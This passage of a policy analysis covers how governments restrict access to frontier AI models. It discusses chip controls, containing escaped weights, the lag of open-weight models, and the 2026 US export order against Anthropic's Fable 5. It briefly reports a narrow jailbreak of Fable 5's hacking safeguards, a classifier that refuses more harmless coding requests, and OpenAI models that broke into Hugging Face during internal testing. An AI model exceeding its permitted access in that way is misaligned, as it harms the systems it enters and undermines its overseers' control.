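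Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits to controlling compute. Some specialised models need little compute and may still be dangerous, and chip controls give people a reason to divert hardware or develop alternatives. They also warn that these controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power, which are common objections to access restrictions. They suggest exempting small-scale computing, which would leave cheap, narrow models outside the chip rules. These models would also be hard to control through access rules, because if a small laboratory can afford to train a dangerous biology model, so can some of the people that a provider would refuse.

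### Why containment may fail once the model exists

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what would cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI development. He mainly argues that preventing a dangerous model is far easier than containing one. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include any system that could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either.

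Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few can run it. If one copy needed eight chips, a training cluster of 10,000 could run 1,250 copies, and a smuggler would need just eight chips to run one. To prevent dangerous training, a government can watch the large data centres, but to contain a model whose weights have escaped, it has to watch every small cluster that could run the model, including clusters abroad.

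Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even if every copy were gone, rival governments would have no good way to verify it. Developers usually train a model as many copies spread over many chips, and they save versions along the way. A company could keep a copy more easily than an outside thief could steal one.

Barnett therefore proposes that states ban training above a compute threshold and move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres. They would also track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, because he does not consider those catastrophically dangerous.

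This is a serious objection to relying on access rules alone, but its force depends on how much assurance a government needs. If one escaped copy is enough for a catastrophe, an access rule that works 99 times in 100 will eventually fail. A leaky rule may still prevent a good deal of harm if the danger grows with the number of people who have the model and how long they have it. Barnett says his measures are less useful to governments that will accept considerably lower assurance. Governments implicitly accept it when they adopt most access restrictions.

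Barnett's alternative, chip control, is much harder to start than an access rule, which one country can impose on a few companies within weeks. Chip control requires the United States and China to agree to intrusive inspections. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept them, although he cites the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. Chip control can also be evaded, because smuggled chips leave no formal records and researchers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters.

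Controls on access and compute can support each other. Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and promoting cloud access instead, to keep the hardware in a few places that officials can track. This would also strengthen access rules, because someone who obtained a forbidden model would have fewer places to run it unobserved.

### How long a restriction on closed models might last

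Excludability depends on what a refused user can get elsewhere, such as an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models. He counts from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the developer published the open-weight model's weights. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index for all scores so that models from different years share a scale.

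Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and nobody had by 3 December, when it reached 93 days. Several other open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Amazon Ergo at 175.

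Other measures give different answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months from January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally. By contrast, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a second Artificial Analysis score that places Kimi K3.1 Pro behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

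Hacking ability matters more here than general ability, and it has changed quickly. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation in July, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. AISI estimated in the same month that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on offensive cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. By December it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks), though neither model completed the hardest one.

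A government that restricts only closed models can therefore expect to keep a given ability from determined users for somewhere between two and ten months. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will become available without safeguards. That is useful if defenders can act within the period, as they often can by repairing software. It would help less against a threat that takes years to prepare for. (What these substitutes do to the expected harm comes later.)

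These figures may not predict the lag under a real restriction very well. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap is longer when measured from a closed model's creation than from its release. Rival developers also learn from closed models they can use, and would lose that help if a government kept those models off the market. But customers refused access would take their money to the rivals. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

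### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy, and the block lasted until late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses the block as a natural experiment to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code and every action is time-stamped.

The study compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, before and after the ban. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. The result estimates the ban's effect, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

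In the first two working days, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a finished version of a program, but the difference disappeared over the next three. Programmers without a listed organisation showed no significant change, and neither group changed significantly on broader measures such as total activity.

Italians looked for ways to get past the block. The share of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by roughly 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time finding these workarounds and then gone back to working normally.

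*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version of the study, replaces the first. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and finds no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output. Italians resolved fewer reported problems, but less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, although Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider that it may simply have distracted them. The halving in the first version was a brief effect on one kind of output by one group, and the larger study does not show that the ban seriously harmed Italian programming. The jump in circumvention appears in both versions.

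The ban was a weak test of excludability. It removed only one product, while Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot stayed available, and programmers had much less reason to depend on AI in 2023 than they do now. The study also did not cover dangerous uses.

A block based on location can do little, because users can get round it with widely available tools. User vetting would be harder to evade this way, since hiding one's location does not provide a university post or a verified identity. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that many employers forbid circumvention tools on their devices and networks. A national block may therefore restrict companies and universities more than private individuals at home, which is roughly the opposite of what preventing misuse requires.

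### Foreign suppliers, copied models and stolen weights

A government could try to close the open-weight route by forbidding its own developers to publish weights. In the United States, this would have removed the weaker models and left the stronger foreign one available. On 3 December 2026, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Foreign suppliers also compete on price. Willison notes that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5.

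Foreign governments may have their own reasons to restrict what their companies release. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on Reuters. If rules like these came to cover published weights, the two countries with the strongest open-weight models could end up with similar policies without signing an agreement. Until then, controlling chips is the stronger option, because they have few enough foreign suppliers for several governments to coordinate.

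Distillation gives a foreign developer another way to catch up, by training its own model on the answers a provider sells. Access rules help somewhat against this, because copying a substantial part of a model's ability generally takes many answers, and a provider can notice or limit unusual volume. The same limits would do little against a single attacker who needs only a few good answers. Chip controls also help against distillation, since the developer still needs compute to train its model.

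A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model instead of an imitation. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If closed models are a similar size, a developer has to protect a fairly small file that exists in many copies and that a number of employees need for their work. Access rules do not cover a stolen copy. Company security does more to prevent the theft, and chip controls do more to limit what the thief can do afterwards.

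Theft and publication still have different consequences. Thousands of people can download published weights on the first day, whereas a state that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself. Barnett allows that the authorities might be able to stop the spread if only a limited group had the weights, although they could hardly verify that no further copies existed. A theft by a foreign intelligence service might be bad but still leave the restriction useful to a government that worries mostly about terrorists. The thief's intentions are less reassuring to a government that worries about losing control of the model itself, because every copy would be dangerous.

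### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Data does worst on the four-property test, at least when the dangerous material is already public. A developer can still leave that material out of its own training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA, the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws while keeping its general programming skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account unusually frank for a product launch.

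Moonshot compared two versions on an internal test that involves finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled setting. The version without these precautions scored 90.5%, and the one with them scored 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 had scored only 33%. The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations and left the new model far better at hacking than Kimi K3. AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 applies to the version with the precautions.

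Hacking may be an especially hard ability to remove. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a model that learns to program well will also learn some hacking. Moonshot's removal may also have come late. The launch announcement on the company's website describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the underlying model had presumably already learned from any hacking material in K3's original training text. A developer that filtered its data from the start might achieve a larger drop. Virology might also be easier to separate, because the most dangerous material is more specialised and a chatbot needs it for little else.

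The result also matters for compute limits. The two Kimi models share a base model, and the rise from 33% to 81% came from further training. A regulator that looked only at the size of the original training run would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

Unlike a filter on a provider's server, data removal still applies after someone downloads the weights. But a person with enough skill and compute can undo it by training the model further on the missing material, if they can find it. Finding it is easy for common hacking techniques but may be difficult for unpublished biological research.

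Leaving dangerous material out of training data also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, and a model that is worse at finding flaws will help them less. Developers could reduce this harm by combining data and access controls. They would train the models they publish without the dangerous material. They would also train a version on all the data, keep its weights private, and offer it through a hosted service only to vetted laboratories and security teams.

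## What happened when the United States restricted frontier models in 2026?

Anthropic used a similar arrangement in June 2026, though it did not release the weights of either version. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 ran on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software. Three days after the release, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned nineteen days later.

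Lawyers, plaintiffs and the companies have published a good deal about those nineteen days. Much less is certain about the programme that followed, in which officials help choose who uses a new model first. The government has kept the programme's rules secret, and many accounts of it come from anonymous sources.

### The voluntary order of 2 June

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the government's alarm to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its first Mythos model. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In its opening section, he credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

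The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to write a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Under that framework, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer could ask officials whether its model was a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it, and help officials choose those partners, who might get the model before the public did.

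Agencies also had to build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models passed the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Because the test measures hacking, a model with dangerous knowledge of virology but ordinary hacking ability might fall below the threshold.

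The draft that Trump had refused to sign in May allowed 90 days for the review. The Next Web describes that review as mandatory, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as voluntary. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the signed version a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". In a social media post that Daily, Halse and colleagues quote, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach".

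The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory system of licences, preclearance or permits. This reassured companies about the new framework but did not affect agencies' powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

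Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain help with software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could export or transfer either model, or give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented. (Lawyers dispute whether the department had this power, a question for the next section.)

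Anthropic had very little time to respond. The pro-democracy nonprofit Protect Democracy alleges in its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September in a suit over government records, that the department gave the company ninety minutes. The allegation fits Anthropic's own account that the order took effect immediately.

Anthropic complied and objected publicly the same day. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The company argued that recalling every model with a similar flaw "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It repeated its support for a statutory power to block unsafe releases, but said this order lacked the transparent process it had in mind.

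Accounts of the danger differ widely. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown describe a bypass that exposed the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the hardest part of Amazon's demonstration. If so, the shutdown withheld little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and it published the full comparison only on 30 June. But the claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has not published a technical case.

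### Why a rule about foreigners shut the models off for everyone

The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but it covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle as well as a customer in Toronto. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and the letter applied the same idea to access. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped the engineer, and it would have shut out Americans travelling abroad, whom the letter did not mention.

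To comply with the order, Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality, but it had no reliable way to check this in real time. An email address or payment card does not show citizenship. Many people also use a model through another company's software, so the model's developer may not know who they are. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Because the order was already in effect, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by turning the models off for everybody.

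A provider that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks. The checks would make the next such order less disruptive, but every user would have to hand over identity documents in case the government one day restricted the model.

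Customers had no warning either. Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Its founder describes it as a maker of AI-powered litigation software for attorneys (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*). That work seems far removed from the cyberattacks that worried the government.

### Approved partners and the limited release of GPT-5.6

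On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. It let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than any filter. It also suggests that the original government order had cut off the wrong people, since Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5 for defence.

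OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day but limited access to what it called "a small group of trusted partners". The company said it had limited access at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". The company described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

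No public document shows that the government ordered OpenAI to do anything. The Center for American Progress argues that no order was needed, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference about motive, but the timing and the way the limit ended both support it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which OpenAI would not have needed if it had only been doing officials a favour.

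### The terms on which the controls ended

Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by changing Fable 5 and making promises. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests and answers, to recognise the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

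The new classifier also blocks somewhat more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers had complained about such refusals even before the order, because Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic had chosen this wide margin to make it harder for a partial jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is less clear why the models had to stay off for so long.

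The company made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

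Lutnick announced the end of the controls on 30 June. He said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He gave more detail in a letter to the company, which Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW describes. Anthropic had agreed to find and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

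Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The licence requirement was gone, but Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial one from an emergency. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says the June flaw would score very low on added ability. A shared scale would have given the two sides the same criteria to argue about, but it would not have settled the dispute, because the government might have scored the flaw differently.

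### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

A delay helps only if defenders use it. Executive Order 14409 also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, with voluntary participation by companies. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It would collect reports of flaws from many industries and prioritize them. According to Protect Democracy, the announcement did not name any participating companies or specify the terms of participation or legal authority.

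The plan soon shrank. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes a 14 August fact sheet from the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in which Gold Eagle sorts incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes the rest to an existing platform. Commentators doubted that the platform's operators could handle reports as fast as AI produces them, and worried that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

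Gold Eagle also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let that protection lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since renewed it for short periods. At the launch, a senior official conceded that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. If companies stop sharing what they find, withholding a model still slows attackers, but defenders gain less from the delay.

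### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Anthropic and OpenAI had run their own early-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, for models capable of hacking. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report of 17 July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials had taken over choosing which companies got access. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

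Better evidence came from Protect Democracy's lawsuit, although the government refused to release any of the records. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, sent the group an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 28 emails and letters to AI companies dated from 25 June to 17 September. These messages identified partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government withheld them partly because it had taken the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the office.

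This suggests that the developer submits a list of customers and the office tells it which ones are cleared. It supports the anonymous sources' main claim, that officials decide who gets early access. The White House official's denial may also be true in a narrow sense, since clearing customers for early access differs from approving a release. Outsiders cannot tell how many names the office rejected. If it rejected none, the programme would work more like a notification requirement than a veto.

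A company that wants to join has little to go on. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, a September report, suggests that trusted-partner status may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and describes widespread confusion about the programme. The government has published neither the criteria nor the list. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way in at all, although they maintain much of the software that a hacking model would be used to attack. (The danger that officials will favour friends, or large companies, comes later.)

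### The framework that outsiders could not read

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the framework on time but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

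The White House went through the framework with several large technology companies the next day, according to Forlini (2026). What is public about its contents comes mostly from people briefed on such meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relays their description:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either.
- It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
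- During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.
- Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

The sources also told Axios that officials wanted to see models as close to release as possible. That timing keeps testers from examining a version that the developer will later change, but it leaves the model unreviewed for most of its time inside the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

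The framework's exclusion of open-weight models is the other large gap, because those models trail closed ones by only months. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the hacking test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also criticised the decision. In a September letter obtained by Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the document to be published.

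Secrecy could also keep companies out of the programme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. If the voluntary review covered only the invited companies, it would miss a dangerous model from a newcomer.

The October index confirms that the framework exists and is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under several exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act, including the one for national security. That exemption is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, although the government may have classified it later or may be relying mainly on the exemptions for internal deliberation. A judge could order its release, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on this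 as of early November.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that officials act without published rules or clear authority from Congress. In a later article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. That matters to Britain, whose AISI helped test Fable 5 before its release.

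### The position in December

By autumn the administration had started to put more weight on companies' internal practices. At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

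The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

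The controls are meant to ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They address incidents like the Hugging Face breach more directly than a list of approved customers does. However, they do not replace the trusted-partner programme, whose rules were still unpublished when the index came out, or remove the threat of another Commerce Department letter. Senator Mark Warner has proposed replacing the voluntary reviews with mandatory ones run by the NSA, with penalties for companies that refuse. This would at least make the government's role explicit.

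### How fast, precise and reversible the restrictions were

The three models give a rough comparison of an emergency recall with a limit set before launch.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after public release | Three days after release to selected partners | Before release |
| How it acted | Licence requirement | Licence requirement | Request to the company |
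| Customers with access at first | None | None | A small group of trusted partners |
| First easing | 1 July, for users worldwide | 26 June, for approved US organisations | 8 July, clearance for a broad launch |

A government can quickly cut off access to a closed model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide on a Friday evening in response to one letter from the US government, without a court order, new law or foreign agreement. This worked only because Anthropic held the weights and chose to obey.

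The restrictions were poorly targeted at first but became more precise. The first letter was aimed at foreigners but affected everyone, including the defenders the government most wanted to help. The second let in named organisations, which was far more exact but left out anyone the government did not know. The new classifier let the public back in and blocked one kind of behaviour, but it also refused more ordinary requests from programmers. If Anthropic and the government had agreed in June on how to rate a jailbreak, they might have gone straight to the classifier, perhaps with a temporary limit on the affected requests while engineers trained it.

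The shutdown was also technically easy to reverse, since Anthropic could restore Fable 5 a day after the controls ended. The political effects have lasted longer. Anthropic's promises cover future models, Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls, and the list of cleared partners was still growing in September.

The harm to lawful users is harder to measure. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it, and they could still use the company's other models. Firms that had already built Fable 5 into a product lost more, as did the partners who went two weeks or longer without Mythos 5. OpenAI's customers only had to wait for access they had never had. If officials raise their doubts about a model before launch, they cause much less disruption for everyone, but officials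 had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch and the flaw still came to light afterwards.

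## Which laws allow such restrictions, and which limit them?

No American court has decided whether the June letter to Anthropic was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in a Washington federal court on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and an emergency-powers law. The suit ended without a ruling after foreign users regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane.

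The European Union and China have laws written for AI services, while American officials had to adapt an export law. A court would first ask whether Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to restrict access to AI outputs, and then whether the Constitution allows the restriction.

### What export law lets the Commerce Department do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, but an "is-informed" letter, like the one sent to Anthropic, is quicker. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the department has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment,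 naming customers that might be involved in weapons programmes. The letters stay private, and a public rule often follows.

According to Mayer Brown, one of the June letter's two grounds was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about such access. But the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, not just the particular countries the regulation concerns.

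The other ground is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section also calls for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify those technologies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June decision, saying it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. If the two models never went through the interagency process, a challenger could argue that Congress had not authorised an interim control on them.

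Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers would have to show that officials had exceeded their authority under the act or violated the Constitution.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports an item when it sends the item out of the United States. A "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from an American physics laboratory, treats the release as an export to the person's country of citizenship. If a Canadian engineer in Seattle studies the plans of a controlled machine, the plans have in effect been exported to Canada.

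It is not clear that a foreign engineer receives a release under US export rules when she asks Fable 5 to debug a program. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or learns of it through a spoken or written exchange. The engineer sees the model's answer, but not its weights or training code.

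BIS took a similar view of ordinary cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. It said that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority, although legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing law.

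The government's best reply is probably that a frontier model differs from rented accounting software because its answers can contain controlled technology. An answer that explains to a foreign user how to make a controlled component may well count as a release of technology through a written exchange. But this argument only supports control of particular answers, so it would justify a filter on dangerous subjects much more easily than a letter that also stopped foreigners from using the model to draft contracts.

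The department would also have to explain what it was controlling. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown could find no such item in the letter. An earlier rule, from January 2025, covered weights instead of models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Export law fits weights better, because a company that sends them to a foreign buyer has clearly transmitted something abroad. However, the regulations generally exclude published software that anyone can freely obtain, so they largely don't cover open-weight models.

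Making the June executive order mandatory would not have avoided these problems. A separate commentary in Just Security argues that a permit scheme needs a statute, and that courts would immediately frustrate a scheme that lacked one. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the litigation risks of AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) also think Congress would have to act, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political importance.

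### Is an AI's answer anyone's speech?

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The free-speech argument against access restrictions has three premises: that an AI's output is speech, that someone with constitutional rights is speaking or listening, and that the government's reason is too weak to override that person's rights.

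In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the legal scholar Salib argues that even if an AI output is speech, no one with constitutional rights is the speaker. The developer isn't the speaker because it builds a general model to answer questions on almost anything. GPT-4 can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, for example, though presumably no engineer at OpenAI intended to communicate that. Safety training doesn't make the developer the speaker either, just as teaching a child to be kind doesn't make a mother the author of every kind thing the child says. Nor is the user the speaker, since someone who asks a friend for a haiku hasn't written it. The AI itself has no constitutional rights, and the company that owns it has only the rights of the people who make it up, none of whom was speaking.

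Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, replies that developers express themselves when they choose training data, training goals and guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed social media companies' right to decide which posts to carry. A magazine editor doesn't have to agree with every article she prints, which weakens Salib's point about the rootworm. But she can read an article before printing it, while nobody at OpenAI can read an answer before the model writes it. Another article in Lawfare treats language models themselves as "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity.

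Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect outputs that people use a model to create, treating them as human speech amplified by a tool. A user controls a model less than a painter controls a brush, but still means to express something. Their paper is a tentative guide to what courts will do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a summary on the website of the institute that supervised the work, presents the paper as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

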